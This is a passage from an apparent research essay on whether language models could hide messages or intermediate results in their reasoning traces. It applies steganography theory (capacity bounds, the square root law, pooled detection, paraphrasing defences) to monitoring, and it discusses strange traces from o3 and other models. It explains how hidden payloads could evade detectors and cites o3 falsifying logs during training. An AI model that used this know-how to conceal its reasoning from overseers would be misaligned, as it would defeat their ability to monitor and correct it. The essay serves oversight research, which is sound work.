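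It is harder to say where a model would keep the secret key. The key is fundamental in Wang and Moulin's *Perfectly Secure Steganography* because, if well designed, it makes the distributions with and without a hidden message match. A dishonest operator of the sampling software could keep a key on a machine that the warden never sees. A network's only lasting secret is its weights, which the developer has but cannot decipher. Because the weights are the same for every trace, a warden with enough traces and unlimited computing power could, in principle, search for the key. This rules out perfect security over an unlimited number of traces but leaves computational security possible. Christ and colleagues mention earlier work in which Goldwasser and others used cryptography to plant undetectable backdoors, which are secret ways to change a network's behaviour. People planted those secrets deliberately,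 so the work is not evidence that ordinary training would create one.

Two different models might not need to share a secret beforehand. In *Public-Key Steganography*, von Ahn and Hopper gave protocols that let parties who have never met exchange hidden messages, and even agree on a key, while a warden watches. No such protocol can work against a warden with unlimited computing power, but against a realistic one, Simmons's prisoners could agree on a key after their arrest. The receiver would still need a private key that the warden could not obtain, and if the warden can see all of a model's weights and inputs, the model has no obvious place to keep one.

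### Who draws the token

The last condition is control of the random choices. Christ and colleagues hide their watermark in the sampling step, where a program draws each token from the network's probabilities. The scheme in *HiTMS* (2026) likewise uses secret bits instead of random ones to make each sampling choice, and users install *SparSamp* (2025) by replacing a model's sampling component.

*Steganography Without Modification* (2026) describes a channel that doesn't change even the sampling component. Software usually gets its random numbers from a generator, and the generator's starting number, called the seed, determines the whole sequence. A sender who chooses the seed can use the message as the seed, and the receiver recovers it from the text. In one test, a search through all $2^{32}$ possible seeds took about 12 seconds. A warden could run the same search, but ordinary text also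 has a seed, so finding one is not evidence of a message.

All these schemes suit a person who controls the software. In ordinary use, a network doesn't control the random draw of each token and can influence the text only through the probabilities it assigns. None of the theorems covers what a warden could do with this fact in a reasoning trace, so the rest of this argument is an inference from their definitions.

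Suppose that a network must convey two encrypted bits by choosing among "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore", but an honest program picks the word at random according to the network's probabilities. To make the right word appear reliably, the network must give it a probability close to 100%. The encrypted bits look random, so a warden who reads many such traces still sees each word about a quarter of the time. If the warden can also read the probabilities, they will see near certainty where an ordinary network would be undecided.

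A warden without access to the probabilities can estimate them by keeping the prompt and preceding text fixed and redrawing the next token. Ten ordinary draws would all produce the same word about once in 260,000 tries, whereas the hiding network would produce the same word nearly every time. The network could instead raise the chosen word's probability only to 40% and spread the message over many positions, but in 200 redraws at one position, that word would still appear about 80 times instead of 50.

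Redrawing whole traces is a weaker test than redrawing only what follows a fixed opening. The watermark that Christ and colleagues designed stays hidden under repeated prompting because its pattern depends on the opening tokens, which vary between replies. A network could likewise make its coded choices depend on its earlier words. Each new trace would then contain a different pattern, and the warden would see the repetition only by holding the earlier words fixed.

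A fresh trace can still help to locate a message. Hopper and colleagues point out that a warden can destroy any message hidden in the sender's text by replacing the text with a new, independent draw. This works if the message was in the draws, as it would be with a dishonest operator, and the warden supplies the random numbers for the new trace. If the message was in the probabilities, the same network will put it into the new trace too.

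Christ and colleagues also proved that users who cannot run the original model can remove any undetectable watermark, provided the service lets them request one token at a time and supply the reply so far with each request. Each token must then follow the original probabilities almost exactly, since otherwise a detector could notice the difference. They estimated that this would raise the cost of an 8,000-token reply from $0.48 to about $960 at 2023 prices for GPT-4.

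Even with access to the probabilities, the warden needs to know what they would ordinarily be. A network may assign nearly all the probability to one next word for innocent reasons, and if it learned to hide messages in training, its probabilities already reflect that. One way around this is to change the suspected payload in the prompt and compare the resulting traces. If a receiver can read a one-bit message correctly 99% of the time when both values are equally likely, the texts for the two values must differ greatly, with a total variation distance of at least 0.98, because this distance limits the receiver's accuracy just as it limits any detector's. But changing the prompt also changes the trace for legitimate reasons, and the warden must first guess the payload.

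### No universal detector

If one-way functions exist, a single well-designed hiding scheme can evade every efficient detector that examines only the text. Perfectly secure schemes evade even detectors with unlimited computing power. Anwar and colleagues cite this limit on detection as a reason to examine how a reasoning trace affects its reader's decisions as well as the trace itself. Cruder schemes remain detectable, and a classifier that looks for telltale strings or skewed word counts may still catch most messages hidden by a careless sender.

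The theorems show what is possible for a sender who has a cipher, a secret key and control of the draws, and who already knows the message. They do not show that any trained model uses such a scheme. A model that hides its reasoning must also work out what to hide. *NEST*, an evaluation of 34 models, describes this as computing an intermediate result and embedding it in a coherent answer to an unrelated question, both in a single forward pass. For the proofs to apply, the model would also have to perform something equivalent to encryption while still choosing words in their usual proportions. Experiments would have to determine whether training could produce such a model.

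## How much can be hidden in a reasoning trace

The risk from a hidden message depends partly on how long it can be. One hidden bit could tell another agent whether to go ahead with a plan, but it could not convey the plan. Steganographic capacity is the greatest number of bits per symbol that a sender can hide while the receiver still reads them reliably and the warden's evidence stays within a stated limit. The total a sender can safely hide grows in proportion to the length of the text if hiding leaves the distribution of text exactly unchanged, but only about as fast as the square root of the length if hiding changes the distribution even slightly.

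### Capacity under perfect security

Wang and Moulin consider texts of $N$ symbols that can each convey any one of $2^{NR}$ messages, where $R$ is the rate in bits per symbol. Capacity is the highest rate at which the receiver's chance of error shrinks to zero as $N$ grows, while the stego and cover distributions remain identical. For a sender who may write any text and a warden who only reads, they prove that

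$$C=H(S)=-\sum_s p(s)\log_2 p(s).$$

This is the entropy of the cover, the average number of random bits needed to produce one symbol of it.

The sender cannot exceed this limit because a source with entropy $H$ produces only about $2^{NH}$ typical texts of length $N$, and each message needs at least one text of its own. The sender can approach the limit by running a compression program backwards. An ideal compressor turns ordinary text into random-looking bits, so its decompressor turns such bits into ordinary text. In the version Barni and colleagues describe for images, the sender passes the message through the decompressor, and the receiver recovers it by compressing the image.

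The 60:40 choice between "so" and "therefore" has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The coupling described earlier conveys only about 0.61 bits per choice, because "so" is ambiguous. A code that spans many choices can come close to 0.97.

A sender who must edit an existing text can hide less than one who writes the text from scratch. In Wang and Moulin's example, the cover is a string of random bits with a capacity of one bit per symbol. If the sender may change at most a tenth of the symbols, the capacity falls to 0.47 bits per symbol. A model writes its own trace, so the relevant limit is the higher one, which assumes no restriction on changes.

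Wang and Moulin assume that each symbol is independent of the others, which is not true of language. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) extended perfectly secure hiding to sources in which each symbol may depend on up to $k$ earlier ones, and the sender needs to know only $k$.

### How a detector limits capacity

A real warden uses some particular detector, which may be far from ideal. Harmsen and Pearlman (2008), in *Capacity of Steganographic Channels*, therefore treat capacity as a property of the detector as well as of the channel. Any detector divides the texts of length $n$ into those that raise an alarm and a permitted set $\mathcal P_n$. If the text reaches the receiver unchanged, the capacity is the rate at which the permitted set grows:

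$$C=\liminf_{n\to\infty}\frac1n\log_2|\mathcal P_n|.$$

One of their examples is a detector that raises an alarm at any string of bits with more ones than zeros. It forbids about half of all strings, yet the capacity remains one bit per symbol, because halving the number of permitted strings shortens the longest possible hidden message by only one bit, however long the text is. To reduce capacity, a detector has to remove options throughout the text. A monitor that rejects incoherent or irrelevant reasoning removes most possible strings of words, but the sender can still choose any acceptable wording of a coherent trace.

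With two detectors, the capacity is at most the lower of the capacities that each allows alone. The formula assumes that the sender knows the detector, so it describes the warden's worst case. It also agrees with Wang and Moulin's result. A detector that passes only texts typical of the cover passes about $2^{nH}$ texts, so the capacity is $H$.

### The square root law

A network that had learned to hide messages would probably match the cover distribution only approximately. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, summarises the consequence as a square root law, which states that for long texts, the amount a sender can hide securely is proportional to the square root of the space available.

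The law follows from a short calculation. Suppose ordinary symbols have distribution $P$, and the sender replaces each one, with probability $r$, by a symbol drawn from another distribution $Q$. The warden then sees the mixture $P+r(Q-P)$. For small $r$, the relative entropy per symbol is

$$-\sum_s P(s)\ln\!\left(1+r\,\frac{Q(s)-P(s)}{P(s)}\right)\approx -r\sum_s\big(Q(s)-P(s)\big)+\frac{r^2}{2}\sum_s\frac{(Q(s)-P(s))^2}{P(s)}.$$

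The first sum is zero, because the probabilities in $P$ and in $Q$ both add up to 1. What remains is $cr^2$, where

$$c=\frac12\sum_s\frac{(Q(s)-P(s))^2}{P(s)}.$$

Over $n$ independent symbols the total is $ncr^2$. To keep this below a limit $\varepsilon$, the sender can alter at most

$$m=rn\le\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon n}{c}}$$

symbols. With $c=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.02$, which holds a detector to 55% accuracy, the sender can make about 14 changes in 10,000 tokens and 141 in a million. A text a hundred times as long allows only ten times as many changes.

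Bash and colleagues also trace the law to the fact that relative entropy grows with the square of a small disturbance. The constant $c$ is half the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sharply a distribution changes with a parameter, here the rate of alteration. Filler and Fridrich (2009), in *Fisher Information Determines Capacity of ε-Secure Steganography*, use Fisher information to measure the security of schemes that alter each symbol independently.

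The calculation shows that a sender who replaces few enough choices is safe, and Ker's proof also shows that a detector that only counts words can catch one who replaces too many. In 10,000 ordinary choices between "so" and "therefore", "therefore" appears about 4,000 times, with a standard deviation of 49. Replacing $m$ of these choices with coin tosses adds $0.1m$ occurrences on average. Here $c$ is about 0.021, so the sender can safely replace 98 choices, which adds about ten occurrences, well within the ordinary variation. Replacing 2,000 adds about 200, or four standard deviations. Whenever $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, the excess eventually exceeds the random variation.

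The law applies only if the altered symbols occur in different proportions than they do in ordinary text. The following limits for $\varepsilon=0.02$ show how the two extremes differ.

| Distribution of the altered tokens | Average changes allowed in 10,000 tokens | Average changes allowed in 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to ordinary text ($c=0$) | No limit | No limit |
| Ordinary tokens in different proportions ($c=1$) | 14 | 141 |
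| Tokens that ordinary text never contains | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The last row is for the telltale string described earlier, which the sender can safely use in only one text out of 50, regardless of length.

A change can carry more than one bit because its position also carries information. According to Bash and colleagues, suitable codes hide about $\log n$ bits per change, which makes the total payload proportional to $\sqrt n\log n$. There are about $2^{150}$ ways to place 14 changes among 10,000 tokens and about $2^{2000}$ ways to place 141 among a million, so texts of these lengths could hide roughly 150 and 2,000 bits.

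The number of bits per token still falls towards zero as the text grows. Ker concluded that researchers should reconsider all their work based on an embedding rate, since any fixed rate eventually leads to certain detection. Wang and Moulin make a related criticism of one of Cachin's definitions, which calls a scheme perfectly secure if the relative entropy per symbol tends to zero. The total relative entropy can still grow without limit, and the warden's errors then disappear.

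Ker reports that for the square root law to hold against a warden with unlimited computing power, the secret key must be at least proportional in length to the payload. Otherwise the warden can exploit the small number of possible hiding places. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity for Markov Covers* (Filler, Ker and Fridrich, 2009) extended the law to sources where each symbol depends on its immediate predecessors. Ker conjectured that it holds more widely if the influence of earlier symbols fades exponentially. A reasoning trace may not satisfy even this wider condition, because it may repeat a number from thousands of tokens earlier. *The Square Root Law of Steganographic Capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) tested real methods of hiding data in images and found that the performance of the detectors of the time followed the law.

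Those detectors were not ideal, and a sender could exploit that. El-Arsh, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2021), in *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia*, calculated the most that a sender could hide from the best possible detector. This limit was far smaller than the payloads reported for practical schemes, which only had to escape existing detectors. The square root law may therefore greatly understate how much can get past an ordinary monitor.

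### When the warden pools many traces

A developer can collect a very large number of traces from one model. Ker's *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* poses the general problem with the example of a criminal who hides data among the pictures on his computer. The sender divides a message among many objects (batch steganography), and the warden combines the evidence from all of them into one verdict (pooled steganalysis). The warden usually runs a detector on each object and feeds the scores into a pooling function, as *Transformers for Pooled Steganalysis* (2025) describes.

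The sender's best way to divide a payload among objects depends on how the warden combines the objects' scores. If the warden counts the objects with positive scores, the sender should fill a few objects completely, because the count ignores how high each score is. If the warden averages the scores, the division makes no difference. Ker found that against a likelihood ratio test, the sender should spread a very small payload thinly but concentrate a larger one. Under all three methods, the safe payload grew as the square root of the number of objects, as long as the scores did not have too many extreme values.

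Ker tested these predictions on 14,000 images. When the payload was 0.1% of the images' total capacity, pooling 100 images gave the warden no useful evidence and pooling 1,000 gave unreliable results. Reliability rose rapidly as the warden pooled more than 1,000 images.

Suppose a model writes a million traces of 10,000 tokens each. If the warden judges each trace alone, the earlier limit allows 14 changes per trace. If the warden pools all ten billion tokens, the limit is about 14,000 changes in total, or one change for every 71 traces. A model that regularly used an imperfect scheme would therefore have almost no safe capacity against a warden who pooled everything and knew exactly what ordinary text looked like.

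That knowledge has to be very accurate. A detector that scores every innocent object slightly too high produces the same results as an accurate detector examining objects that each hold a small payload. In Ker's main set of images, this bias was only 0.00018 on a scale where 1 means a full object, but in some other kinds of image it was commonly 0.005 or more, enough to cause a great many false alarms in the pooled tests. Averaging doesn't help, because it reduces random error but not bias. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the average of 400 scores has a standard deviation of 0.005, equal to a bias of 0.005. With 10,000 scores, that bias is five times the standard deviation of the average.

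A sender can also beat the square root law by choosing where to hide the message. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2025), the sender used a detector to put more of the message into images whose scores hardly changed. When the warden used the same detector, one such sender's safe payload grew as $n^{0.79}$ to $n^{0.85}$ for batches of 16 to 4,096 images. When the warden used a different detector, the exponent generally fell, in one pairing to 0.50, and it could fall even when the warden's detector was no better than the sender's. This gives developers a reason to keep at least one detector out of training, so that a model cannot learn which texts that detector overlooks.

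### How much room hidden reasoning needs

Under perfect security, the capacity of a trace is its total entropy given the prompt. This equals the expected sum of its token entropies,

$$H_t=-\sum_j P_t(j)\log_2P_t(j),$$

where $P_t(j)$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $t$. The entropy is far from even, and *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that an average over a whole trace masks the few positions where the model is really undecided.

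*Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) sampled a million tokens of reasoning and found that 80% had an entropy below 0.672. If that figure is in nats, as is usual in machine learning, it is almost exactly the entropy of the choice between "so" and "therefore". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

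If a fifth of the tokens have at least 0.672 nats of entropy each, the average over all tokens is at least 0.13 nats, or 0.19 bits. A trace of 10,000 tokens then has at least 1,900 bits, enough for about 240 characters of plain text at eight bits each.

Hidden reasoning may need much less than that. A model tracking whether a list contains an odd or even number of heads has to record one bit after each item. Recording the ball's position in Schulz and colleagues' five-cup task takes $\log_2 5$, or about 2.3 bits, and recording a running total between 0 and 499 takes about 9 bits. The table compares these requirements with a trace of 10,000 tokens, assuming all values are equally likely and coding is ideal.

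| Value the model must record | Bits per step | Steps with perfect security (1,900 bits) | Steps with 14 detectable changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even | 1 | 1,900 | 28 |
| Ball under one of five cups | 2.3 | 820 | 17 |
| Running total from 0 to 499 | 9 | 210 | 14 |

The last column accounts for the model having to read each value before it takes the next step, so it cannot encode many values together, which would use the 14 changes more efficiently. The model needs no change when the existing wording already indicates the right value, which happens half the time if the value is only "odd" or "even". Perfectly secure schemes also lose efficiency over short stretches of text, so the third column is optimistic. At 0.19 bits per token, a nine-bit total uses the entropy of about 47 tokens.

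Even so, a long trace probably has enough room for a short hidden calculation. Capacity would be a tighter constraint if a model were hiding a long document, or if it used an imperfect scheme in every trace and a warden pooled the evidence across traces.

Some of the entropy may be hard to use. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) divides a model's choices in a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider: the total is 12" into scaffolding, routing and content. Most high-entropy tokens are connectives like "wait" and "thus". Choosing "wait" may lead the model to check its work, so using this choice to record a bit might also change the visible reasoning. It is unclear how often this would happen. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus on whether high-entropy tokens mark real forks in the reasoning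 or only uncertainty.

### Storing a result is different from sending a message

The capacity theorems concern a receiver who does not know the message and could not work it out. An intermediate result is different, because the prompt already determines it. Suppose a prompt $q$ lists 1,000 coin flips, and let $Z$ record whether the number of heads is odd or even. Anyone who has the prompt and enough time can calculate $Z$, so its entropy given the prompt is zero. For any trace $X$, it follows that

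$$H(Z\mid q)=0\quad\text{and}\quad I(Z;X\mid q)=0,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount by which reading $X$ reduces uncertainty about $Z$. By Shannon's measure, a trace that states the result gives a reader of the prompt no information at all.

The statement can still be useful to a reader with limited computing power. A model may be unable to count 1,000 flips in one forward pass, but it can read one word that records the count so far. Ordinary visible reasoning works the same way. If the sampling software always takes the most probable token, the capacity is zero, but the trace can still openly store results that help the model reach the answer. Zero capacity therefore doesn't rule out that the trace also stores results covertly, in wording that the model always produces for that prompt.

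A limit on bits also does not limit how much computation a trace can save. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question, whether the answer took one step or a million to compute. The table above therefore shows how much memory a calculation needs, but not how much computation that memory makes possible. A measure of how useful a trace is to its reader has to account for the reader's computing power, as theories of usable information do.

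The limits on detection are more robust than the limits on capacity. If a model's wording departs from ordinary text for the same prompt, each departure adds to the warden's evidence, whether the model is sending a message or storing a result. The square root law still limits how many changes an imperfect scheme can make without being detected. But the law can be applied only if the warden has ordinary text for comparison, and a model that always records hidden results in its traces provides none.

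A warden looking for stored results can often work out the hidden value from the prompt, whereas a warden looking for a message must guess the payload. In the coin-flip task, a developer could generate thousands of prompts, calculate the count at each step and check whether the model's choice of words varies with it. If the model wrote "so" for an even count and "therefore" for an odd one, a tally would reveal the code. If the code also depended on the preceding words in a complicated way, the tally could miss it even though a later forward pass read the value correctly.

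## The lack of a reference for ordinary reasoning

A developer checking a model's reasoning traces for hidden messages would ideally start with traces known to contain none. Classical detectors start from such a sample, or from a mathematical description of ordinary text. Nobody has either for reasoning traces, and it is hard to see where a clean sample could come from.

### How a detector learns what is ordinary

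A warden who knew both the cover and the stego distribution could use the likelihood-ratio test described earlier. In practice, as Barni and colleagues explain, the most recent image detectors are neural networks that learn the difference from examples of covers and stego objects. For text, *Exploiting Language Model for Efficient Linguistic Steganalysis* (2021) describes how researchers first chose features by hand and later let neural networks find them, treating detection as ordinary text classification in both cases.

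This method needs a stego set of texts, which contain hidden messages, and a clean set, which don't. A warden who knows the hiding scheme can easily produce the stego set by running the scheme. For the clean set, researchers have mostly used text that people wrote for other reasons. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 60 detection methods and found that film reviews, tweets and news had become the standard test material. We can reasonably assume that hardly any film reviews contain a hidden message.

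A tester cannot make that assumption about a model under suspicion. Anwar and colleagues call building a reference from the model's own traces circular, because to collect benign traces, the tester must first identify which ones are steganographic, which is what the detector is meant to do.

A small calculation shows what happens if the tester goes ahead anyway. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the reference traces and a share $\mu$ of the traces under test carry messages hidden by the same scheme. Each collection is then a mixture of $P_C$ and $P_s$, and the difference between the mixtures is $(\mu-\lambda)(P_s-P_C)$. The total variation distance between them is therefore

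$$\mathrm{TV}_{\text{observed}}=|\mu-\lambda|\;\mathrm{TV}(P_s,P_C).$$

Comparing two collections of traces reveals only a change in how often the model hides something. If it hides messages in 30% of the traces in each collection, the collections look identical, however crude the scheme. If the share rises from 30% in one to 40% in the other, a detector that examines one trace at a time can identify which collection a trace came from with at most 55% accuracy.

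The calculation also assumes that ordinary text stays the same, which is doubtful for a model in training. A camera fixes many properties of a photograph before anyone hides data in it, but the training that might teach a model to hide messages also determines how it ordinarily writes. *The unintelligibility is ours*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek gave its V3.2 model slightly less reward for long traces and for traces that mixed languages. Different penalties would have changed V3.2's ordinary style.

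Suppose training moves a model from writing "so" 60% of the time to writing it 50% of the time, for reasons unrelated to hidden messages. The word now appears in its traces as often as in those of a model that would otherwise still write "so" 60% of the time but uses the choice of word to send random bits. No test of these proportions can tell the two models apart, even with unlimited data. The tester would have to know what the model would write if it were hiding nothing, and no such version of the model exists to sample from.

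### What happens when the reference is wrong

Researchers in image steganalysis have long dealt with detectors trained on the wrong kind of innocent images, a problem they call cover-source mismatch. It arises, for example, when the test images come from a different camera, have a different resolution or have been filtered, according to *Detection of Classifier Inconsistencies in Image Steganalysis* (2019). These differences change the fine noise that detectors use to identify a hidden message. Detectors trained on the field's standard databases therefore fail on real-world images of unknown origin, as *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) reports.

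Abecidan, Itier and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Geometry to Mitigate CSM in Steganalysis*, measured the loss. They processed photographs in 1,000 ways, varying only the denoising, the downsampling and the sharpening, and trained a detector on each resulting source. The hiding method and the payload stayed the same throughout. When they tested a detector on new images from its own source, its error rate was between 11% and 30%, depending on the source, where guessing would give 50%. They then calculated the "regret" of using a detector trained on source $s$ to examine target $t$:

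$$R_{s,t}=P_E(\text{trained on }s,\text{ tested on }t)-P_E(\text{trained on }t,\text{ tested on }t),$$

where $P_E$ is the error rate. A real investigator would not know the target's source, so they tried several ways of choosing a detector from unlabelled target images. Three of them gave these results when half the target images held messages.

| How the investigator chooses the training source | Median added error (percentage points) | Largest added error (percentage points) | Targets with more than 5 points of added error |
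|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among eight representative sources | 8.0 | 26.1 | 89% |
| Best match for each image separately | 1.4 | 25 | 8.7% |
| Source whose features have the most similar geometry | 0.7 | 16 | 2.0% |

With the majority vote, a detector that would have a 20% error rate on the right source typically has a 28% error rate. The better methods remove most of this added error, but they choose from a library of sources that the researchers built from photographs they knew to be clean, and a tester of reasoning traces has no clean source to put in such a library.

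The detector can also learn from the wrong hiding scheme. An image detector in *Multi-Contextual Design of Convolutional Neural Network for Steganalysis* (2021) had an error rate of 7.6% against the method it was trained on and 33% against another method with the same payload. Some techniques need no labelled training set. *Deep Learning in steganography and steganalysis from 2015 to 2018* (2019) describes one that uses only the suspect images, but the investigator has to embed further messages in them with the algorithm the sender used, and so has to know what it was. A tester who suspects that a model has invented its own convention knows neither the cover source nor the scheme.

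Mismatch can also make a detector look better than it is. In the experiments for *Frustratingly Easy Edit-based Linguistic Steganography with a Masked Language Model* (2021), detectors distinguished real news articles from GPT-2-generated text containing hidden messages far too easily. The researchers suspected that the detectors were picking up the difference between news and the web pages GPT-2 was trained on, so they used web text for the comparison instead. Likewise, a classifier that separates a model's traces from some reference with 99% accuracy might have learned to recognise only the model's style.

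### Substitutes for a clean sample

One possible reference is the same model before reinforcement learning, the training stage in which a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat the choices it made in successful attempts. A difference between the two is almost inevitable, since the training is meant to change how the model reasons. Finding no difference would be more informative, because it would suggest that reinforcement learning had not introduced a scheme for hiding messages of the kind the detector can identify.

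Comparing a model with an earlier version would not show that the earlier version was clean. A model can pick up conventions from its training text, which may include the traces of older models. A participant in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* notes that Anthropic trained its Claude 4.5 models on traces from earlier ones before reinforcement learning. Any habit in those traces, innocent or not, could already be in the baseline.

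A checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through reinforcement learning, is closer to the finished model in skill and style. But ordinary wording can change a good deal between checkpoints. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya followed OpenAI's reasoning model o3 through part of its training. The model rarely used the words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" early on, but later used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whoever or whatever might be checking or grading it. In one test scenario, reasoning about being checked or graded became steadily more common while the traces stayed about the same length, so longer traces do not explain the change.

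A word count would show that "scoreboard" had become more frequent, but not that its meaning had changed. The researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, but they could then read the passages, many of which were openly about grading. A difference between checkpoints can therefore help a reader find passages worth examining, but it is poor evidence that those passages conceal anything.

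Traces can also change in a way that looks reassuring. In a scenario that tempted o3 to falsify a log, the share of traces containing reasoning about oversight or reward fell from 54.9% at the end of this training to 2.7% in the released model. Falsification and other misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model might have started behaving well for good reasons, or it might have stopped writing down its reasoning about being checked. The researchers were still working on a way to distinguish the two. A tester who used the released model's traces as the reference for ordinary reasoning would be assuming the first explanation.

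Normal reasoning varies substantially between models and training procedures, as Anwar and colleagues point out, so another company's model is a poor reference even though it may be more independent. Reasoning varies even between related models from one company. According to an OpenAI document quoted in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, the testing organisation Apollo found that 0.55% of the tokens in GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. A detector calibrated on GPT-5 would register a 34-fold increase, but the foreign words often made sense in their English sentences and were more common where the reasoning had deteriorated into repetitive loops. If two models' traces did match, the tester would still have to check whether one had learned from the other's output, or both from the same source. Agreement between models with nothing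 in common would be better evidence, but only against a scheme that just one of them used.

Many researchers avoid choosing a reference by asking a language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. The result depends on the model's implicit standard of normal writing, which nobody has specified. Anwar and colleagues argue that this leads to both missed messages and false alarms, because hidden content can look entirely normal and odd text can be a harmless by-product of training. An alarm shows that the text is unusual by the model's standard. If there is no alarm, the trace probably contains no crude cipher, but a model without the key is no better than any other reader at detecting a well-designed scheme.

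Legibility is a loose standard. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that earlier work defined it inconsistently, and warns that a trace can be coherent line by line while skipping critical steps that only a strong model could fill in. A strong model judging legibility might fill in the missing steps and pass a trace that a weaker monitor or a person could not follow.

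Language models used as judges and human readers also disagree about how legible reasoning is. In a 2025 paper on illegible reasoning, Arun Jose had a language model score traces from many reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1-Zero scored 4.59 for illegibility and its successor R1 scored 4.30, although DeepSeek had trained R1 partly to make its reasoning more readable. A commenter on the post *The unintelligibility is ours* who had used R1 extensively said its traces were usually quite legible and doubted Jose's result. The post's author had read hundreds of traces from other open-weight models without finding comparable gibberish. Jose had replied to an earlier suggestion that the companies hosting the models were to blame, but the disagreement remained unresolved.

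### Strange text that may hide nothing

The best-known strange traces come from o3, and Schoen and colleagues documented them in a 2025 paper on covert misbehaviour by AI models. The traces include strings such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and words like "vantage" and "overshadow" recur where they make no apparent sense. In some traces "overshadow" was up to 60,000 times as frequent as in ordinary web text, according to the same online discussion. The odd words were more common when the model answered difficult science questions than in tests designed to tempt it to scheme, which is not what one would expect if they served to hide scheming.

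A researcher who worked on that paper added that the extreme repetition seemed to come almost entirely from safety training, which OpenAI applied after training the model's capabilities. Before that stage, words had already shifted in meaning, but the traces looked much less degenerate.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) lists six possible causes of strange text in model reasoning, only one of which is deliberate obfuscation. The model may instead have developed a more efficient private language, or the strange words may be "spandrels", accidental by-products of training. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a successful attempt slightly more likely, so if a model happens to repeat a word after good reasoning, training can reinforce the repetition too. The other three possibilities are that filler helps the model break out of a repetitive line of thought,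 that its language drifts because nothing keeps it stable, and that conflicting tendencies within the model interfere with each other.

Deleting the strange words can help distinguish these explanations. Performance should drop a great deal if the words belong to a working language, and slightly or not at all if they are spandrels. Jose expected a small drop when he commented on 1a3orn's post shortly before his own paper appeared. The paper reported a much larger one, with accuracy falling by 53% when models had to answer from only the legible parts of their traces. But when a model attempted the same question repeatedly, its more legible attempts were neither more nor less accurate than the others.

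The first result suggests that the illegible parts helped, and the second suggests that their illegibility did not. Deletion is also a rough test because, as Jose noted in his comment, a model that has lost tokens it would normally write is working from unfamiliar text, which could hurt its performance whatever those tokens meant. He also suggested that strange words might help only by giving the network extra forward passes, in which case they would carry no hidden message.

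On long puzzles, DeepSeek V3.2 drops verbs and spaces and abbreviates names. *The unintelligibility is ours* found that this shorthand did not compress the text in the examples it checked. "Dg" takes two tokens while "Dog" takes one, and a 92-token passage in shorthand took only 89 tokens when written out in full. The model also made a Chinese spelling mistake typical of people who type phonetically and pick the wrong character with the same sound. The post concludes that the model was imitating people's hurried notes. This is persuasive for those examples, but a model could imitate human shorthand and also store information in it.

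The problem has continued in models newer than o3. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. Anthropic used AI tools to review several hundred thousand transcripts from Mythos 5's training, according to a passage reproduced in Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*. In a few training environments, long attempts contained invented jargon, unusual punctuation and emojis. The model typically returned to more normal language shortly before using a tool or replying to a person.

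That switch isn't necessarily concealment, since people also tidy up their notes before showing them to anyone. The review found little sign of deceptive actions. In the published sample, the model is working through a card game, and cards and moves are recognisable among the symbols and expressions of frustration. The text is hard to follow but isn't made to look innocuous, so any monitor would notice it.

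Statistical comparisons and judges can still select such passages for closer study. Anwar and colleagues suggest screening first with statistical methods that take little compute, then testing how a trace affects its readers' decisions. These tests need no clean sample.

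## Paraphrasing as a way to remove hidden messages

A developer who cannot tell whether a trace contains a hidden message can still try to destroy any message it might contain. The usual method is to have a second language model paraphrase the trace before its intended reader sees it. This requires no sample of ordinary reasoning, because the second model rewrites every trace.

### A noisy channel between writing and reading

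A paraphraser is an active warden because it changes the messages it passes on. *Informed stego-systems in active warden context* (2008) models such a warden's changes as noise added to a signal, and measures capacity as the most bits per sample that a sender can embed at a given noise level. Harmsen and Pearlman also add noise before the detector to represent distortions such as compression.

Let $M$ be the hidden message, $X$ the trace as the model wrote it, and $Y$ the paraphrase. If the paraphraser learns about the message only from the trace, the data-processing inequality gives, for any fixed prompt and key,

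$$I(M;Y)\le I(M;X).$$

Rewriting cannot increase the payload if the paraphraser's only information about the hidden value comes from the text it rewrites. A paraphraser with the same weights and prompt as the sender might work out the value independently and encode it again.

How much of the payload remains depends on which of the sender's choices the paraphraser preserves. Suppose it extracts the meaning of the trace, $f(X)$, and writes a new text from that alone. The paraphrase then depends on the trace only through its meaning, so $I(M;Y)\le I(M;f(X))$. If the paraphrase also keeps the meaning intact, a reader can recover $f(X)$ from it, so it conveys at least that much about the message. The two limits coincide:

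$$I(M;Y)=I(M;f(X)).$$

An ideal paraphraser removes everything that only the wording carries and nothing that the meaning carries.

Suppose a model is working out the sides of a rectangle. In its trace, it chooses between "so" and "therefore" ten times, decides whether to find the length or the width first, and checks its formula on one of four test cases. If all the options are equally likely, these choices can carry 13 bits. The table shows the maximum number of these bits that can survive each rewriter.

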